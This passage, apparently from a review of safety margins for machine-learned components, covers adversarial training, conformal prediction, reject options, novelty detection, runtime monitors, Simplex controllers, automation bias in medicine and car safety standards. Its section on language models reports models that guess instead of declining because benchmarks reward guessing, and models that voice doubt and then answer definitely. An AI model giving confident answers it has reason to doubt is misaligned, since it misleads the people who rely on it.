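Salvatore and colleagues also suggest why robustness is so difficult. They measured how many independent directions the images of one class vary in. Real photographs in CIFAR-10 varied in about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class, many of which look like noise to a person, varied in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a truck is close to one of them. Even the most robust networks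 they tested were still far from the figure for real photographs.

Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by more than the table suggests. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the adversarially trained model was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. The record holder is only about a point below the ordinary network in the table, but the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right. The record holder makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as that classifier.

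Adversarial training looks like a poor tradeoff for most safety purposes. Mohseni and colleagues class deliberate attacks as a security problem, and rain or dirt on a lens will hardly ever produce the worst possible change to every pixel. Adversarial training makes more sense where someone has a reason to attack, such as to get past a face-recognition lock.

### Prediction sets that widen

Conformal prediction adds a reserve to a model's output without changing the model. The system gives a set of labels instead of one, and the set should include the correct label with a chosen frequency, known as the coverage.

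Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has 999 labelled images that were not used in training. The developer scores each image as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. If this is 0.7, the system outputs every label with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives a shape a 60% probability of being a pedestrian, 35% a cyclist and 5% a plastic bag, the output is "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car can prepare for both.

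The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it assumes that the 999 images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if the car moves to a city with different weather. The developer also needs at least 999 images to guarantee 99.9% coverage without including every possible label, and about a million to guarantee no more than one miss in a million.

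Coverage is also an average, so like average accuracy, it can hide dangerously poor results for one group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, used the same kind of bird images with a coverage target of 90%. In one case, the sets included the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. These birds made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so they hardly affected it.

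Giving each group its own threshold raised the worst group's coverage by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining. The worst group's coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. For reliable sets, the choice of threshold therefore mattered far more than the choice between ordinary and group training.

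Conformal prediction doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, because the model's best guess stays the same, but it makes the output less informative. The bird task has only two labels, so a wider set contains both and gives the user no information. Octadion and colleagues found that group training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller once each group had its own threshold, so group training and conformal prediction can work together.

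### Disturbances that nobody listed

Each of these reserves covers only the disturbances that someone specified in advance, which is a serious weakness. Group training covers changes in the mix of known groups, and adversarial training covers small changes to colour values. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which shifting or rotating an image fooled leading models. In others, changing only hue and saturation cut the accuracy of image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training with a limit of 8 steps per colour value does not cover such changes. A bridge with a safety factor of 2, however, has spare strength whether the extra load is a parade, a snowdrift or something that no engineer considered.

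The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Hansson notes that a safety factor usually protects against one type of failure, and that engineers may use different factors for permanent bending and metal fatigue. A bridge with plenty of spare strength against one can still fail from the other. Group training also covers some causes that nobody listed. For example, its protection against a doubling in the share of night driving is the same whether the cause is a new bus timetable or a football tournament.

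Engineers know the few quantities, such as stress, that capture most of what can go wrong with a bridge, but nobody has found such a quantity for images. Reserves inside a model are worth having against known dangers, but they give much less protection against unknown ones than a bridge's safety factor does.

### Reserves outside the model

Designers can recover some of that protection by putting the reserve in the rest of the system, where it can be measured in units of distance or speed. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it a very large margin.

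Suppose the object is a person, and the detector recognises this only at 50 metres. The car starts to brake half a second later, at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 69 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 59 km/h. A car that has already slowed to 60 km/h stops in 28 metres, which gives a safety factor of about 1.8. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it still stops in 43 metres.

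The spare distance is like extra steel in a bridge because it protects against more than one fault, including weak brakes and a late detector. Following distance provides a similar margin. A car that needs half a second to react and follows two seconds behind another car with equally good brakes could take four times as long to react before they collided.

The National Academies support this with an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument depends on the car detecting when it needs to slow down. If the detector classifies a child as a plastic bag with high confidence, the car will not slow down. Prediction sets could provide a warning. For example, the car could slow whenever the set includes "pedestrian". But with one threshold for all conditions, the warning might fail most often for people in unusual surroundings, as it did for the waterbirds on land.

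A fixed speed limit needs no warning, but it makes every trip longer. Designers can combine a modest limit that always applies with a lower one for when the detector's output is uncertain.

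## Experiments on systems that fail safely

A car that slows down when its pedestrian detector is uncertain needs a way to measure that uncertainty, but no instrument in the car measures whether the detector is wrong. A steam boiler doesn't have this problem, because the pressure that makes it dangerous also pushes the safety valve open.

To fail safely, a system with a learned component has to detect that the component may be wrong, pass the decision to something else (a person, a second program or the brakes), and then reach a safe state before anyone gets hurt. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only about 86% of the time. Most experiments seem to test only the detection step.

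### Declining to answer

The simplest response to doubt is the reject option: the model declines to answer, and usually a person decides instead. The model $h$ answers an input $x$ only when a confidence score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, which is different from the coverage of a prediction set. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives:

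$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(g(X) \ge \tau) \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr(h(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge \tau)$$

A higher threshold lowers the coverage and normally lowers the risk too.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low dates from the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks, using the network's highest label probability as the confidence score. After the user chooses an error limit, the method tries a series of confidence thresholds on labelled images that were not used in training, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be at each one. The chosen threshold keeps the error rate on answered images below the limit with 99.9% probability, provided that the images in use come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

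| Task | Error limit | Images answered | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), five guesses allowed | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, one guess allowed | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |

The method worked as promised on all four tasks, but on two of them the network had to reject about three quarters of the images.

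Without rejection, the CIFAR-10 network would have got about 650 of every 10,000 images wrong. With the 1% limit, it declined about 2,140 of the 10,000 and made about 70 mistakes on the rest. It would have got about 570 of the declined images wrong and the other 1,570 right, so nearly three quarters of the images handed to a person would have needed no help. The 70 remaining mistakes are a greater safety concern, because the network was confident about them and nobody would check them.

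Networks have improved so much since 2017 that the best CIFAR-10 classifier could now meet the 1% limit without declining any images. *SelectiveNet* (2019), also by Geifman and El-Yaniv, trained the reject option together with the classifier. On one set of images, this reduced selective risk by 8.5% to 26.8% compared with older methods. But *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that in large comparisons, simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat on well-trained image classifiers.

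The scores could still be much better. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a perfect score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. A network that is right about 75% of the time could then answer 75% of the inputs without a mistake. One of Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet networks was about that accurate, but when it answered 77% of the images, it got 15% of those answers wrong.

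Developers often try to improve a model's confidence scores by calibrating them, so that answers with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual kind of calibration hardly helps a model choose which inputs to decline. It rescales the scores but rarely changes their order, so the model declines almost the same inputs as before. Methods that changed the order, such as combining several models, worked better.

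### Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and is usually least confident near a boundary between regions. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that judging confidence by distance from the boundary makes sense only where there are many training examples, because the boundary there runs through inputs that really are ambiguous. Where there are none, only the model's built-in assumptions determine the boundary, so distance from it means very little.

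Suppose a model has learned to tell bicycles from lorries by their length. The bicycles in its training data were about 2 metres long and the lorries about 10, so it puts the boundary at 6 metres. For an object $x$ metres long, it gives the probability of a lorry as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-6)}}$$

The model gives a 7-metre vehicle a 73% probability of being a lorry, and a 10-metre vehicle 98%. It also classifies a 30-metre tram as a lorry, with an estimated chance of error of about 4 in 100 billion, even though its training data contained nothing like a tram. A reject option based on this confidence would decline to classify some ordinary vans but accept the tram as a lorry.

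For this reason, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending every input with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence. This rule would cover the unusual IBM employee in Australia. It is easy to apply when an input has a few dozen named features, but much harder for a camera image, because nearly every image is a new combination of pixels.

Prediction sets have a similar weakness. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models that match images to text, using sketches instead of photographs. The sets were supposed to contain the correct label 90% of the time, but only 59% to 85% of the largest sets, those with more than 100 labels, contained it. These figures are rough because few sets were this large, but a system should probably treat such a set as a reason to decline to answer.

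### Asking several networks, or the same one many times

Another way to estimate uncertainty, which takes more computation, is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree where the training data largely determines the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. Disagreement can therefore reveal epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. It is less useful for detecting uncertainty in the input itself, such as when a parked van blocks the view.

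Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The system runs the same image through it many times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network implementation that needed 128 passes for each estimate. If a pass takes 5 milliseconds and the computer runs them one after another, the estimate takes 0.64 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h covers 18 metres in that time. Running the passes in parallel would avoid the delay but require a much more powerful computer.

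The extra work of Monte Carlo dropout does not always improve the result. When Geifman and El-Yaniv's networks made one guess per image on 60% of the ImageNet images, the error rate was 10% with the simple confidence score and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. The two methods performed almost equally well on the two CIFAR datasets.

A learned failure predictor takes less computation to run. Developers train a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong, or add an extra output to the first model that does this. Mohseni and colleagues built one for a steering network by training a "student" model to predict the size of the main model's errors. The predictor learns from recorded mistakes, so it should work best on mistakes of the same kind and has little basis for judging unfamiliar cases such as the tram.

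### Language models that should say "I don't know"

Language models can decline in words, without a separate score. Most tests of language models, however, reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of success is better than a blank. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

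$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the test deducts nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because developers optimise their models for those tests.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on over 35,000 questions that they could not properly answer. One question asked how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

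These models are old, but some newer ones have the same problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 38% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5's average confidence was lower (69% against 86%), so a system that rejected low-confidence answers might have caught more of GPT-5's mistakes.

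Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They asked eight recent models 194 questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer among the options and once without it. When the correct answer was included, the models declined to answer between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing it raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average.

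ChatGPT Astra declined to answer most often, 63% of the time when the correct answer was available and about 74% when it wasn't. Its declining was therefore very weak evidence that the correct answer was missing. Its caution could still be useful, because a model that doesn't know a fact has good reason to decline in both cases, and Astra was the most accurate of the eight models when it did answer.

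Some tests now penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining. In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

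Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, did this for only 4% of the questions they did not answer correctly. The next-lowest rate was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has fewer than two billion parameters. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate alone does not make a model useful. Still, the Gemini results show that training can make a large model often decline questions it can't answer correctly.

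A model can also check its own answers before it gives them. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters used its own checks to choose which 80% of the questions in a science test to answer, which reduced its error rate from 37% to 27%. On a test of common misconceptions, the checks reduced the error rate from 44% to 40%, and a simple score based on the probabilities of the words in the answer did better.

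### Detecting what is new

Novelty detection tests whether an input resembles the training data, rather than measuring the model's confidence. The usual method computes the network's internal representation of the input, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and measures its distance from the representations of known examples. If the distance is large, the detector flags the input.

The method can work only if the network represents a new object differently from familiar ones. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. For example, a network might learn to tell cars from lorries by size and shape alone. The task doesn't require it to represent flames, so it may represent a burning car the same way as any other car. The method will miss a new object that differs from the known ones only in a way that never varied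 in the training data.

In an experiment Dietterich describes, researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then gave it images from all ten. Images from the six known classes formed clusters away from the centre of the network's representation. Most images from the four new classes stayed near the centre, where a detector could pick them out, but many landed inside the known clusters. No distance measure can separate these images from familiar ones, because the network has already discarded the difference.

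Training on far more varied data helps a lot with detecting novelty. Dietterich credits large general-purpose vision models with major improvements, and gives the example of a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. A network trained without images of one can still represent it as unlike anything in its training data if it has learned to represent wheels, boards and riders. But Dietterich says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

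It is also hard to measure how well a novelty detector works. The National Academies point out that once developers have collected examples of something new, they will usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer new. Developers can hold some examples back for testing, but the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those examples, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

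### A million inputs

Even a detector with excellent test results can raise far more false alarms than true ones, because novel inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of the novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the familiar ones. Out of a million inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

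The detector raises about 105 false alarms for each true one, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. If it checks ten camera images a second, it processes a million in about 28 hours and raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. In practice the false alarms would come in bursts, because successive images are similar.

To have only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would have to raise false alarms on only about one in 10,500 familiar inputs. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more novel inputs. They can also require two detectors to agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, together they would catch about 90 of the 100 novel inputs and raise only about 100 false alarms. Two detectors that use the same camera and similar training data would do worse.

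The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. A car that eases off the accelerator every ten seconds is annoying, but one that brakes hard that often will cause collisions. It therefore makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence, with mild caution for a weak alarm and an emergency stop only for a strong one.

### Monitors that check rules

A run-time monitor can avoid some of these problems by checking the component's behaviour against a written rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Whenever a pedestrian was within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector had to report the person with more than 80% confidence in at least 90% of the images. Software turned this rule into a small program that used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

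Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenes, the detector broke the rule 31 times without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 94%, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes.

In one case, low sun blinded the camera and the detector stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor registered that a person it had been tracking at close range had disappeared without leaving the area. In another case, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dropped from 95% to 60% for three images.

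In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's only information about the street comes from the camera and the detector's output, and its rule did not cover this mistake. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule against it, but their example compares the detector's label with the true one. The true label is available in a simulator, but on the road a person or another system would have to supply it.

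The 94% detection rate comes from a test that favoured the monitor, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks. With only 31 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 scenes, but Yang and Wang point out that this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or one needless intervention in every 28 scenes. The published results cover only detection, not whether the car would have stopped in time.

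### Handing over to a simpler controller

Yang and Wang distinguish three ways a system can respond once a monitor has raised an alarm. It can move to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping; switch to a backup that keeps working; or continue with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed and with a longer following distance.

Engineers call one form of the second response Simplex. A complex controller, which may be learned, runs the system most of the time. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to a simple controller, which engineers have verified by conventional methods, when the system nears the edge of the region from which the simple controller can still keep it safe.

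Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because, as the National Academies note, reinforcement learning can find very effective controllers that may also become unstable and crash. Engineers don't need to prove anything about the learned controller. However large it is or badly it behaves, the system stays safe if the monitor, the switch and the simple controller all work as specified.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. Suppose the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond. If the car is travelling at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, the monitor has to switch before the gap falls below

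$$d = v(0.1 + 0.1) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking at 7 metres per second squared, this distance is about 33 metres. Down to that distance, the learned controller can take any action, as long as it doesn't accelerate between two checks. A real design would also have to allow for such acceleration.

The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 54 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches to the simple controller at 33 metres will let the car hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h. Engineers could assume the worst road all the time, but then the simple controller would often take over unnecessarily on dry roads, and the car would lose much of the benefit of the learned controller.

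The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the gap to the obstacle. If that measurement comes from the same learned detector that may have missed the obstacle, the proof gives little assurance of safety. Simplex therefore suits problems where simple sensors can measure the danger directly, such as by reading an aircraft's height or a robot arm's distance from a light curtain, and is less suited to problems that depend on recognising a pedestrian.

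In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban suggests a related split between a learned planner, which proposes manoeuvres, and a separate executor, which has its own sensors and delays or changes any manoeuvre that looks unsafe. The planner then needs only simple checks, but the executor becomes more complicated. Serban proposed this as a research direction and had not tested a design.

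### When the monitor fails with the component

A component and its monitor can fail together, like the three safety valves in one factory hall. The chance of this is

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \Pr(\text{component fails}) \times \Pr(\text{monitor fails} \mid \text{component fails})$$

The last term is the monitor's failure rate in situations where the component fails. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its monitor overlooked one failure in 100 in tests. If fog and darkness cause most of the detector's misses and also impair the monitor, the monitor might overlook half of those misses. Both would then miss one pedestrian in 2,000, fifty times the rate if they failed independently. Testing the monitor on ordinary images would not reveal this.

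The two can fail together if they are trained on the same data, because both will have the same gaps, or if they use the same sensor. The National Academies discuss a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It might check these conditions with satellite positioning for the road and a camera for light and fog. If a learned vision component judges the fog, it will also make mistakes, and the car may continue in conditions it was never designed for.

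Safety engineers traditionally reduce shared failures by building the backup on a different principle. Serban argues that this is often impossible for tasks such as object recognition, because only neural networks are accurate enough, and similar networks have similar weaknesses. Serban did not measure this, and the claim may be too pessimistic because two networks can still use different sensors, such as a camera and radar.

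Partial checks are often possible even when a full backup is not. Serban gives the example of a drone whose vision system reports a bird at an altitude where no birds fly. An altimeter, a conventional and well-understood instrument, is enough to reject the report. The altimeter cannot identify the object, but it fails for entirely different reasons from the camera.

### Too little time, or nowhere safe to stop

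Sending a doubtful case to a person works well when the case can wait. A doctor can look at a scan an hour later. However, if a hospital processed 1,000 scans a day with the coverage of the CIFAR-10 network, somebody would need to read more than 200 of them. A driver who needs two seconds to take over at 100 km/h travels 56 metres first, and people who supervise automation tend to lose attention. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that when a system works in milliseconds, the only suitable options are automatic stops like the dead man's handle.

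Stopping is not always safe either. A car's braking system can't just shut down when it detects a fault. Serban explains that it has to degrade slowly enough for the driver to reach a safe place. Even a manoeuvre designed to reach safety can do harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over. Halting a software agent can also cause damage, for example if a monitor interrupts it after it has deleted the old copy of a database but before it has written the new one.

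Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each situation, not once for the whole system. On an empty street, a car can stop in its lane. In a tunnel or on a level crossing, it should keep moving slowly until it is out, so it needs a backup that can steer as well as brake. An aircraft needs a backup that can fly and land it. The more the backup has to do, the harder it is to keep it simple enough to verify. If it has to recognise a runway or a person on the road, it may need a learned component of its own.

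## Studies of human supervision, standards and safety cases

A person is the obvious choice for a backup that has to recognise a runway or a pedestrian. Human supervision is a procedural safeguard, which means a measure outside the core design. The standards and audits that engineers apply to a whole project are also procedural safeguards.

Varshney proposed better interfaces and more openness for machine learning. The people who set up a model for medicine or lending are often not specialists, and they can cause harm by choosing unsuitable training data or testing the model badly. Software could guide and warn them, for example by alerting a hospital when the same patients appear in its training and test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

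Publishing code lets outsiders search it for hazards. But a model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code, so Varshney wants developers to publish data too. Hospitals can't easily publish patient records, and many companies that publish a model's parameters keep its training data private.

Researchers have done far more experiments on a simpler safeguard, a person who checks the output.

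### Wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. The best-known medical imaging experiment on it is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Much of what follows comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put each of 50 mammograms into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

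| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. From the table, the three groups' overall scores work out to about 62%, 64% and 71%. So only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by copying every suggestion.

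The experiment showed that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it did not measure how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of real systems, and that no patient depended on the answers.

Experience protected readers better against the AI's mistakes in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without AI. Each group produced only 30 such readings, so these percentages are rough.

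A missing warning can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. For safety, missed warnings seem more worrying than false ones, because a reader at least knows where to look when the AI marks a spot wrongly.

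The problem also occurs with human advice. Another experiment gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups' accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Training may not solve the problem either. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. One group received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases and reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

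According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch's other suggested remedies were showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities would help only if they were low when the model was wrong, but a learned model can give very high probabilities for inputs unlike its training data. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

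### When supervision helps

The MASAI trial, the largest in Sánchez's review, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which the readers may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

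AI also helped in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

In a trial with 50 doctors, access to the language model GPT-4 hardly helped with open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old, but the result shows that a person and a capable model together can do worse than the model alone.

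Sánchez suggests the difference comes from how hard the output is to check. When screening software marks a spot, the doctor can look at it again in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

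These benefits are compatible with the harm in the eye-tracking study, because supervised AI can save lives on average and still make certain cancers harder to find. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and the share of those ten that readers find falls from 71% to 39%. Readers then miss about three more cancers, but they make up for this if their detection rate on the other 90 rises by four percentage points.

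Supervisors also have trouble noticing that a system is bad overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have calculated either figure without an audit.

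### Losing the skill to supervise

People who rarely work without AI may get worse at working without it. The only direct evidence of this in Sánchez's review comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

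This is worrying but fairly weak evidence, because the patients or the season may also have changed. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody knows yet whether the effect lasts or occurs in other kinds of work. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors perform without AI and record how often they overrule it. These precautions seem sensible, but nobody has shown that they prevent harm.

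In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki warned that driver assistance can make people complacent and less skilled even when nothing malfunctions. ISO 26262, the main car-safety standard, defines a hazard as caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so they recommended a broader definition. An inattentive operator was a factor in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

### The car standards

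Under that standard, ISO 26262, developers list what could happen if each function malfunctions. They then rate each dangerous event for severity (1 to 3), how likely the relevant driving situation is (exposure, 1 to 4), and how hard the event would be for people to control (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to turn these ratings into a level, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

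For example, if a car suddenly steers itself off a motorway, the ratings might be 3, 4 and 3, which gives level D. If the driver could easily correct the steering, the last rating would be 1 and the level would fall to B.

A pedestrian detector can miss a child in low sun even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such limits and foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion, such as the risk from a competent human driver.

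ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different judgments about the same function. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that lets the driver go hands-free on suitable roads. Its perception software might wrongly judge a road to be suitable. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned this error to ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis found a potentially severe hazard that needed further assessment. The example was analyzed on paper and not tested on the road, but it shows why a low rating under ISO 26262 isn't enough to call a learned component harmless.

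ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional parts around it. If the model cannot meet its safety requirements, the developers have to change the wider design, for example by restricting where the car may drive. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product and requires the maker to argue, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe.

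| Standard | What it covers | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A memory fault deletes the detector's output |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a function that works as intended, and misuse | The detector misses a child in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI model, including its data, testing and monitoring | The training images include too few children |
| UL 4600 | The argument for the whole product | The maker explains why the car is safe enough despite missed pedestrians |

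### Methods that only work on code

Salay and colleagues also examined which of the software methods in ISO 26262 apply to learned components. The standard lists 75 software methods, of which 34 concern individual units of software, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply. They assumed that engineers would write the code connecting the units in the ordinary way. Mohseni and colleagues cite the 40% figure, which covers only the unit-level methods.

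The methods that fail for neural networks deal with the text of a program. One is a rule against using the same variable name for two different things, but a neural network has no such variable names. Other methods, such as the walk-through, need changes. In a walk-through, colleagues read the code together step by step, which is useless when the code is replaced by a list of a million parameters.

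Methods that treat the software as a closed box, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, mostly still work. Fault injection also still works. Engineers deliberately damage the system to see what happens, for example by cutting connections in a network or changing its parameters at random. However, most of the highly recommended methods that carry over unchanged belong to the lower risk levels, so the standard is least useful for the most dangerous systems.

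Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose a method must serve instead of naming the method. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clear, so the standard could ask for any accepted method that increases clarity. This would remove an arbitrary obstacle, but there may be no such method for a large network.

A more basic problem is that the standard calls for a complete specification, and a training set is never complete. Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications where possible. For instance, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, a simple check can reject any detected "pedestrian" above that height. This removes false alarms but doesn't help when the detector misses a real pedestrian.

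They also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers normally make a complex system understandable by dividing it into parts with separate jobs. An end-to-end network may develop something like parts during training, but retraining can rearrange them arbitrarily.

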